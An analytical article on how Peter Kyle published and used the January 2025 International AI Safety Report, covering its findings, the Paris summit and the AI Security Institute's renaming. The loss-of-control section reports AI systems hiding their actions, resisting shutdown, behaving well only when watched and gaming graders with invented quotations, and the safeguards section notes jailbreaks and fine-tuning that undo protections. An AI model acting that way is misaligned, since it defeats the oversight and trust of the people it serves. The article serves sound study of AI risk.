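# Peter Kyle and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025

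## How the report was commissioned and what it found

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) surveys the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. It contains no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the 96 experts who worked on it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris.

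Peter Kyle, a Labour politician, has been the MP for Hove, on the south coast of England, since 2015. As technology secretary, he ran DSIT from July 2024 until September 2025. The previous Conservative government had commissioned the report, and an interim version was already out when Kyle took office, so he published only the final version.

### From Bletchley Park to publication

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, proposed the report on 26 October 2023 in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that governments did not yet share an understanding of AI's risks and could not work together on them until they did. He wanted a panel of experts chosen by governments to publish a report on the state of the science. He also said he would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The report therefore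 began as part of a policy of learning about AI before deciding whether to legislate.

A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November the European Union and the 29 countries there, including the United States and China, agreed to support the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the terms. Britain would commission Bengio as chair and provide a secretariat. The experts would summarise existing research on "frontier" AI, the most capable models, but would do no new research and recommend no policies or regulations. Michelle Donelan, who ran DSIT under Sunak, described the commission as hers in the UK government's May 2024 press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.

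That press release announced the interim report, which came out on 17 May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, according to the catalogue entry for Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Two of the findings listed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* appear almost unchanged in the final text. Experts disagreed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and on the risk of humanity losing control over AI.

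Seven weeks later Labour won the general election and Kyle took over Donelan's department. Bengio stayed on as chair. Scientists, companies and civil society groups commented on the interim version, and the experts added a section on models that anyone can download, a list of gaps in the evidence and a list of problems facing policymakers. They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, signed a joint foreword. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the mandate came from the countries at Bletchley.

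### Who had the last word

The 96 experts (DSIT rounds the number up to 100) belonged to several groups. A writing group, mostly from universities and research institutes, drafted the report with guidance from senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The secretariat was based in the AI Safety Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Eight of the ten secretariat staff the report names worked there, and the other two worked at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

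The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states, "There was no industry or government influence over the content," which is too strong if taken literally. The panel included serving officials, among them DSIT's chief scientific adviser and a member of the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text. The secretariat advised Bengio on whom to appoint as writers and on how to make the report suitable for policymakers.

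Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio had the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording, so governments and companies could argue for changes but not impose them. If the panel could not agree, he settled the matter, and members who still objected could have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as his inspiration for the arrangement. DSIT also compared the two in the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. In both cases, governments nominate experts, the experts assess published research and note where they disagree, and governments choose the policy. In *Final report of the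 IPCC of AI*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin also compared their timing, since the AI reports help prepare for summits much as the IPCC does for the annual UN climate conferences.

The AI report was less international than the comparison with the IPCC suggests. The IPCC belongs to the UN, whereas the British government alone commissioned this report, housed its staff and held the copyright. Britain promised to host the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed a year later.

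### Three questions and three groups of risk

The experts asked what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist for reducing those risks. Their report, published in January 2025, describes the evidence as it stood at the start of December 2024.

Bengio and colleagues described fast progress in AI capabilities, with large gaps. Five years earlier, the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, but now they could hold long conversations and write short programs. Developers were increasing the computing power used for each new generation of models about fourfold a year. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software, the best score had risen from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by May 2024 and then to 42%. AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight, still often failed at tasks with many steps, and nobody could confidently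 predict how capabilities would develop next.

The experts grouped the risks by source: people misusing AI, AI malfunctioning, and the wider effects of AI's spread through society.

Criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, although there were no reliable statistics on how often this happened. AI also made persuasive political content cheap to produce, but there was little evidence so far on how well such campaigns worked. AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and one had, with human help, found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The evidence on biological weapons was more worrying and harder to interpret. In some experiments, a model's plans for producing a biological weapon were better than those of human experts with internet access, and one AI company raised its own rating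 of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". But making such a weapon still took a great deal of expertise and equipment, and governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

The experts classed unreliability, bias and loss of control as malfunctions. A chatbot may give false medical or legal advice to someone who does not know its limits. Models showed bias by race, gender, age, disability and political opinion, sometimes in subtle ways. Several studies found that they responded differently to African American English than to standard American English.

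Systemic risks arise even when each AI system works as intended. The experts listed job losses, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. By one estimate, today's AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for the lost ones. Dependence on a few companies is risky because if banks and hospitals all rely on the same model, one bug can hit them all at once.

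Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, complicate many of these risks. Outside researchers can inspect such models and find their flaws, but a developer who discovers a danger after release cannot recall the copies.

The findings on safeguards were bleaker than those on capabilities. Bengio and colleagues judged that developers had made progress, but that no method reliably stopped a model from producing even plainly unsafe output. In adversarial training, for example, developers train a model to resist inputs designed to make it misbehave, but attackers kept finding new inputs that worked, with low to moderate effort. In one study, further training on only ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Developers could not explain why a model gave a particular answer, and they could not quantify the chance of an unforeseen failure, as some nuclear regulators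 require of reactor operators. The experts recommended using several layers of defence, so that if one fails, another may still work.

The International AI Safety Report also identified competition as a source of risk. Competing companies may cut corners on testing, and governments may put less into managing risk if they think it will set them back against other countries. The point about governments applies to Britain too.

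### The evidence dilemma

The experts call the central problem facing governments the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts on weak evidence, its measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

Bengio and colleagues argued that AI differs from other areas where policymakers act under uncertainty because some of its risks emerge suddenly. When a harm grows slowly, officials can measure it and then respond. The experts gave the example of cheating on academic work with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk can appear, the more valuable preparation is and the less useful it is to react afterwards.

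Two arrangements may soften the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance which signs of danger will trigger which precautions. One developer, for instance, had promised extra defences as soon as a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In the second, developers must show that a model is safe before they release it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to do this, through a structured argument called a safety case.

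Both arrangements rely on testing, but the experts' own findings show the limits of this remedy. Existing tests are mostly spot checks that miss hazards and overestimate or underestimate capabilities, and a model that passes can still be unsafe. A trigger that depends on these tests has the same weaknesses.

The dilemma also doesn't settle whether ministers should act or wait. They can cite the danger of pointless rules as a reason to wait, or the danger of being late as a reason to act.

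### Loss of control

The dilemma is most severe for loss of control. The experts used the term for hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They distinguished passive scenarios from active ones.

On the passive route, people hand important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or they stop checking because they trust the results. The AI does nothing to resist them. Research on "automation bias" has documented many cases of people complacently following a machine's recommendations. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. Researchers had not studied this route much.

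On the active route, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. For this to happen, some systems would need to have the capabilities to undermine control and use them to do so.

Bengio and colleagues agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control and posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. They listed ten abilities, including deception, offensive hacking, self-copying and awareness of being tested, that might in some combination change that, but no one knew which combination would be enough. Tests of o1, then OpenAI's newest model, had found rudimentary versions of several of these abilities.

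Someone might instruct a system with such abilities to use them, but the more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers and users. The experts traced this mainly to faults in training. In one study, people short of time graded an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but no more accurate, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

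A more capable system might learn to behave well only while someone is watching. The experts compared this to a dog that stays off the sofa only when its owner is home. They called it a theoretical possibility and said the available experiments gave little indication of how likely it was.

There is also a mathematical argument that a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to escape oversight, because most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. The experts took the argument seriously but doubted how widely it applies. Some of the key mathematical models falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. They also rely on the notion of an AI system's "goals", which nobody can observe directly in general-purpose AI.

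Some experts thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. Much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would progress. According to the report, nobody could rule out that AI would gain the necessary capabilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but at any slower pace this was unlikely.

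The experts also disagreed about the consequences. Some considered human extinction a credible outcome, but the report notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The experts were firmer about the need to prepare. If the risk is real, dealing with it will take a lot of advance work, and a government that waits until the danger is clear may not have time to do it.

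### The late note on o3

After the writing period closed on 5 December 2024, but before the report was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and that on one test of abstract reasoning it had made a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

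Bengio said the gains suggested that a model could get past earlier limits with more computing power for each problem, and that progress might stay fast or even speed up. He told readers of the risk assessments to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them. He added that there was no evidence yet of how o3 performed in the real world.

Models have continued to improve quickly since then, especially at mathematics, coding and working on their own, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the announcement of the second edition.

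## What Kyle said at publication and at the Paris summit

Kyle's main announcement about AI in January 2025 was a plan for economic growth. He published it on 13 January, sixteen days before the International AI Safety Report. When he sent the report to Parliament, he opened his covering letter with the plan.

### The growth plan

Kyle had commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan in July 2024. Matt Clifford, who wrote it, was a technology entrepreneur and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. The plan made 50 recommendations for building up British AI and spreading its use through businesses and public services. In response, the government promised to expand the country's "sovereign" computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, create AI Growth Zones where data centres would get electricity and planning approval sooner, and set up a team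 to support British companies working on the most advanced AI.

Kyle presented this as the next stage after safety. In a written statement to MPs, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), he wrote, "We have led the world on AI safety," and said Britain now had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities. He made the same comparison in the Commons that afternoon, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates. It was the only reference to AI safety in his opening speech.

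Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, asked Kyle about safeguards and public confidence. He committed to having "safety assured from the outset" and said that people who did not feel safe would not explore what AI could do for them. When Lisa Smart, another Liberal Democrat, asked about deepfakes and crime, he again said that safety had to come first so that the public could be reassured.

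This is a good argument for making chatbots reliable, since people stop using products they distrust. It is weaker for the most serious risks in the report. A biological weapon made with AI's help could kill people who had never used AI, and public confidence in the technology would not prevent it.

Clifford also treated safety as a condition of growth. His plan for the UK government, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), listed leadership on safety through the AI Safety Institute among the "crucial prerequisites" without which its ambition "would not be credible". Recommendation 23 was to keep supporting and expanding the institute, including its research on testing models and making society more resilient.

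The government agreed in its response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). DSIT would confirm the institute's funding in the coming spending reviews and consult on a law to address "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models. The government also intended to make the institute a statutory body, with its own legal footing. It gave spring 2025 as the date for these commitments. Even here it mentioned growth first, saying the law would provide regulatory certainty "to help kickstart growth" and protect citizens.

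Kyle told MPs that the government was accepting all 50 recommendations, but in the written response ministers only "partially" agreed to create a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and to use the immigration system to attract AI graduates. On reforming copyright law, they said only that they had launched a consultation. The government still answered each of Clifford's proposals in writing, with a date for delivery. The International AI Safety Report made no proposals, so the government did not have to say what it would do about the findings.

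### What Kyle published on 29 January

In the UK government's press release on the report, Kyle began with the "transformative potential" of AI and its place in the Plan for Change, the Labour government's programme for its time in office. He said AI would help to "kickstart economic growth", improve public services and raise living standards. He then turned to safety, adding, "but I remain clear eyed that safety must be baked in from the outset."

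He also said the report would give decision-makers the scientific evidence they needed to "seize the opportunities of AI". That is an odd description of a survey of risks that, by its own account, does not try to assess AI's benefits comprehensively. A charitable reading is that a government has to know the dangers of a technology before it can use it widely, and the International AI Safety Report makes a similar point. But Kyle mentioned no dangers, and someone who read only his statement could take the report for a guide to adopting AI.

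The other two statements in the release differed from Kyle's in emphasis. Bengio mentioned AI's potential in half a sentence, then said that it posed "significant risks that must be carefully managed by governments worldwide". He was the only one of the three to use the word "risk". Chappaz was closer to Kyle, calling safety a foundation for "building trust and fostering adoption", but she did not mention growth or jobs. She also thanked Bengio and his team and asked for their work to continue in the long term.

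Kyle wrote the same day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In this letter, the more informative of the two texts, he began with a paragraph on the growth plan and then explained who had written the report and how. He repeated its warning that people could enjoy AI's benefits safely only if the risks were managed. He called the report "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety" and described it as significant progress towards an international consensus. He added that it made no policy recommendations.

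All of that was accurate, but the letter is about the report's standing and origins. Kyle did not tell the committee which risks the experts had found most serious, or that they knew of no method that reliably prevented unsafe output. He also did not mention the evidence dilemma, which is directly relevant to a committee that scrutinises ministers' decisions about when to act.

Neither text commits the government to act on any finding. The nearest thing to a commitment is a promise to continue gathering evidence. According to the notes to the press release, Britain would keep the secretariat for the time being and Bengio would remain chair for 2025.

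A third text by Kyle is the foreword he signed with Chappaz in the *International AI Safety Report* itself. The two ministers acknowledged more uncertainty there than Kyle had in the letter, writing that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading and how much it would change. They also wrote that "AI is the defining opportunity of our generation". Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had used almost the same words to launch a growth plan, at the start of his foreword to the government's response to Clifford. The ministers again defended safety as a means to uptake, arguing that nobody would adopt AI without safety because "safety brings trust!"

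Kyle announced one protective measure that week, a voluntary code of practice on the cyber-security of AI, published on 31 January. He hoped it would become the basis of a global standard. The code grew out of a consultation that DSIT opened in May 2024, under the previous government. In a written statement to Parliament on 3 February, he repeated Labour's promise of binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful AI. He did not cite the report or its findings in support of the code or the binding requirements.

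### The report in Paris

The summit opened on 10 February. Starmer did not attend and Kyle represented Britain, as the Press Association reported in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. That morning, the UK government's DSIT invited local authorities to bid for AI Growth Zones in an announcement titled *Government fires starting gun on AI Growth Zones*. In it, Kyle said his message to other governments and AI companies in Paris would be about new jobs, growth, better public services and Britain's position as "an AI pioneer", and that he would "bang the drum" for foreign investment. The announcement does not mention the report, even though he had published it for discussion at the summit. According to Johnson (2025), in the summit preview *AI*, Britain's flagship event at its Paris embassy was called "AI for Growth".

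Tech Monitor reported that Kyle wanted "Western, liberal, democratic" countries to lead the development of AI. He said this after the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just startled investors.

France had planned a different kind of summit from the one at Bletchley Park. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI, which the change of name signalled. The International AI Safety Report was presented at the Paris summit, according to the UK government's page for the report, and seems to have had a cool reception. ITU's *AI Action Summit report*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, calls Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It adds that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR"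 ("too long; didn't read").

The leaders' declaration does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which 30 governments had already backed, although the signatories named science as one of their three guiding principles and reaffirmed their commitment to an international scientific panel on AI at the UN. In the full text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they also praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments that came out of them.

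The summit declaration covers some of the problems in the International AI Safety Report. It includes passages on market concentration, jobs and energy use, all of which the report classes as systemic risks, and a promise to address AI's threat to "information integrity". It contains nothing on biological weapons, AI-assisted hacking or loss of control. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser on the report, was in Paris and told Isle of Wight Radio that the only plan for achieving safety was to have an open and inclusive process, "which is completely meaningless".

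### Why Britain did not sign

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the declaration on 11 February. The signatories included China, India and France, but not the United States or Britain.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted a government spokesperson as saying that Britain "agreed with much" of the declaration. Britain objected that the text did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. The spokesperson pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cyber-security.

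The first complaint was fair. On governance, the signatories called for "a global reflection" and took note of discussions elsewhere. They did not create a body to oversee AI or give new duties to an existing one.

The second was also true, but a note above the text of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", the first of which Britain had hosted. The declaration was therefore never going to cover military AI. The leaders could still have covered the use of AI by terrorists and criminals, which can also threaten national security. If this was what the government meant, the report's chapters on cyber-attacks and biological weapons strongly supported it. The government's spokespeople did not cite those chapters or complain that the declaration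 had left out the report.

Downing Street gave a broader explanation. A spokesman said the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, he said no, and that it had always been clear-eyed about the need to ensure "safety is baked into AI from the outset". This was Kyle's phrase from 29 January, which the spokesman was now using to defend the refusal to sign. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, said there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey's *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (2025).

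These accounts are not quite consistent. The spokesperson's two complaints were about what the leaders had left out, whereas Clark's remark implies that the government disliked something in the text. None of them identified a sentence the government objected to. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Five months later a peer was still asking, and Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, sent him a letter that repeated the spokesperson's wording almost exactly.

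Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit the same day that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Downing Street denied the link, saying "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest." The prime minister's spokesperson went further at a briefing for journalists, saying they "were not aware of the US reasons or position", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

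That second claim is hard to believe. American objections to the wording had become public by Monday 10 February, when Kyle told Politico that Britain was still "in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French". In the same interview he called the United States an "unignorable force". Vance then explained his government's thinking in a speech at the summit.

Britain knew the American position, but no document shows that it refused because the United States did. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal both to strategic alignment with the US and to an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. This seems the most plausible reading, since the government had spent a month courting investment in data centres and had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with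 Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, made the sharpest criticism. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. He was more worried about misinformation, and wanted ministers to stop leaving technology companies to decide how to label and handle misleading AI-generated content.

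The Ada Lovelace Institute was in a more awkward position because it also disliked the declaration. Before the summit ended, it had called the text "not strong enough" (UKTN, *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute*, 2025). Its director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and gave governments no way to hold companies to account (*AI Action Summit*).

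Marcus and the British government therefore agreed that the text lacked substance. She wanted obligations on companies. Ministers were promising such obligations at home and could have used the refusal to call for them, but did not. The declaration contained no binding safeguards, so the refusal weakened none. But Britain risked its reputation, as Dudfield said, and perhaps some of its ability to persuade other governments that it still cared about AI safety, the subject of the summit it had hosted at Bletchley Park.

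### "Faster than anybody imagined"

On 12 February, Kyle opened a Commons debate on a bill about the use of data. The Conservatives' technology spokesman, Alan Mak, included Starmer's absence from Paris in a list of eight "acts of harm" he said Labour had done to science and technology. Onwurah, to whom Kyle had sent the report two weeks before, asked whether a single bill could deal with everything AI might bring, and whether the government planned to do more on data.

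Kyle replied that he had just come from Paris and had seen where the technology was heading. According to Hansard, he said that advances in AI and the move towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) were "happening faster than anybody imagined". He said he could not guarantee that the bill would last for ever, but that it was "fit for the moment in which we are living".

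Kyle exaggerated when he said "anybody", since some of Bengio's experts had expected very fast progress. But he had some grounds for saying it, because OpenAI's o3 model had surprised even Bengio.

If Kyle meant what he said, it had consequences for policy, because the faster AI advanced, the more seriously the experts took loss of control and the riskier it became for a government to wait for firm evidence. Kyle concluded only that a data bill might need updating. He then assured Onwurah that regulators were assessing how "non-frontier" AI, the less advanced kind already in use across the economy, would affect their sectors. "Once we ensure that the technology is safe," he told her, "we can embrace it".

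## How Kyle used the report when he renamed the AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He also used a warning from the International AI Safety Report to support a policy, which he had not done when he published the report.

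### The speech in Munich

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle first discussed growth. He praised the AI Opportunities Action Plan, rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and argued, as he had in January, that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. This time he gave examples of what could go wrong, saying that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code and that criminals had stolen $25 million by posing as bank officials on a video call.

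Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its staff were scientists, not politicians. They studied whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it could undermine human control. They did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias or discrimination.

Kyle supported this with the institute's own results. In 2024, AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the institute tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Kyle did not mention that the International AI Safety Report had reached much the same conclusion about safeguards.

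A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as making images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities in AI that could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Kyle had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

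### One sentence from the report

Kyle cited the report once, towards the end, when he turned from present dangers to future ones and to AI agents that act on their own. He said Bengio's report warned that without people directing AI systems, risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves". He said nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but a country putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure could not ignore them. He added that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

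The warning is a fair summary of part of the report, but the last two claims are Kyle's own. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control "would not necessarily be catastrophic", and its probability is more contested than that of several other risks. The experts also wrote that policymakers would have to consider the costs of preparing and the possibility that the danger would never arise, which is hard to reconcile with "at all costs". A minister may reasonably be more worried than a panel of experts, but Kyle's listeners could not have told which claims were the experts' and which were his.

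"From the models themselves" also covers unreliability and bias, which the experts classed as malfunctions along with loss of control. They considered the harm from unreliability and bias well established, whereas loss of control was still hypothetical. Kyle used the report to justify work on loss of control, but said in the same speech that bias was not the institute's business.

Right after saying "at all costs", Kyle assured his audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". This was accurate, since the institute had no legal power to stop a company releasing a model. But the two statements conflict. If testers found that a model might escape human control, avoiding that at all costs would mean keeping the model off the market, and Kyle did not say who would do this.

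### The written statement ten days later

Kyle told Parliament about the change on 24 February. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, kept the sentence about Bengio's report almost word for word and repeated that Britain could not afford to ignore the risks. He cut the two sentences that called loss of control catastrophic and something to avoid at all costs, and wrote instead that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

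He also left out the assurance about market access and the line about scientists studying how AI could undermine human control. The word "control" does not appear in the statement. A letter Kyle (2025) sent to Chi Onwurah's committee the same day has the same citation and omissions. An MP who read only these two texts would have learned that AI models might themselves be a source of danger, but not what the danger was. Kyle gave no reason for the difference.

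In the statement and the letter, Kyle said who would deal with bias, which he had not done in Munich. He assigned it to two other parts of DSIT's work: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and "AI assurance", which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

DSIT's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, mentions neither the report nor loss of control. Fortune first published Meyer's (2025) *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* the evening before Kyle's speech. Meyer concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok", but the speech contradicts that conclusion.

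### The report's risks and the institute's remit

The table below shows where each risk in the International AI Safety Report appears in the speech, the press release, the statement and the letter.

| Group in the report | Risk | Place in Kyle's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber-attacks | Inside the institute's remit |
| Misuse | Fake content used for fraud and sexual abuse | Inside the remit, under crime |
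| Misuse | Manipulation of public opinion | Not mentioned by name |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Inside the remit in the speech; only risks "from the models themselves" in the statement and letter |
| Malfunctions | Bias and discrimination | Other DSIT work |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers | Not mentioned by name, though AI assurance may cover them |
| Systemic risks | Job losses, concentration of AI research and of the market, environmental damage, loss of privacy, copyright infringement | Not mentioned as risks |

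Kyle's texts cover most of the report's misuse risks but none of its systemic risks. In Munich he mentioned jobs, but only as something AI would create. He also urged democratic countries to "maintain our leadership in AI", while the report lists the concentration of AI research in a few countries as a risk.

Despite these gaps, ministers were already doing some work on systemic risks, such as consulting on copyright. A team of AI testers is also not an obvious choice to supervise energy use or competition between companies. The institute had a sensible rule for choosing its subjects. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, it explained that it concentrated on the risks with the greatest potential for harm and on areas where government had special expertise. It said the interim version of Bengio's report had helped it decide which risks were critical.

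Bias is different, because the institute had worked on it and Kyle explicitly ruled it out. His best argument was that deciding what counts as bias is a political judgement, which scientists should not make for the country. This argument has some merit, since someone has to decide which differences in treatment are unfair. But scientists can measure how differently a model treats two groups and leave that judgement to ministers, just as they can measure a model's knowledge of chemistry without deciding what the law should be.

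### Criticism of the new name

In English, "security" usually suggests protection against an enemy, while "safety" also covers accidents. Chinese uses one word for both (Center for AI Policy, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*). In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, based her main objection on this distinction. She compared the report's broad range of risks with the institute's new remit and argued that it now focused "only on security risks". She added that Britain and the United States had also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, without success.

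The Center for AI Policy likewise described the new focus as limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator". Both descriptions fit the press release better than the speech. Kyle had included the study of human control in the institute's remit, and a machine can escape human control without a human perpetrator.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute focused on bias, telling Fortune that AI systems could amplify social and political biases and cause "concrete harm", which is close to the wording of the International AI Safety Report's summary. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Kyle could hardly dismiss this warning, since he had argued that people would not use AI they did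 not trust.

Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for bias. Kyle only partly addressed this in his statement to Parliament. He did not say that either of the programmes he named would check for bias in the leading models that the institute tests before companies release them.

In the same Independent article, Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet companies. Nearly a year later, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that the renaming was inexplicable and had muddled "two distinct concepts", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

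Other critics doubted that the institute would do security well. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign of growing interest in using advanced AI for defence. She warned that such systems could be hacked and leak sensitive training data. She wanted testing to be independent of industry partnerships, and feared that superficial checks would clear the systems for use too early. Kyle had described the defence partnership only as a way to assess what models can do, not as a plan to deploy them. But her point about independence was apt, because DSIT announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

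### "The priorities they have always focussed on"

In the written statement, Kyle defended the new name as a better description of the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". In the press release, he had gone further and said the institute's work "won't change".

The institute's early testing mostly supports him. The results it published in May 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). Six months later, when the institute had evaluated 16 models, its director and chief technology officer wrote that they focused particularly on "the gravest of risks" (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*). The criminal misuse team was only partly new, since staff working on AI's effects on society were already considering crime in October 2024.

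Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the new name achieved little and wanted a body that promoted the use of AI, but she agreed with Kyle on this point. She said in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons.

"Always" is still too strong. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It lists biased outputs, discrimination and privacy harms among the subjects of the first tests, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

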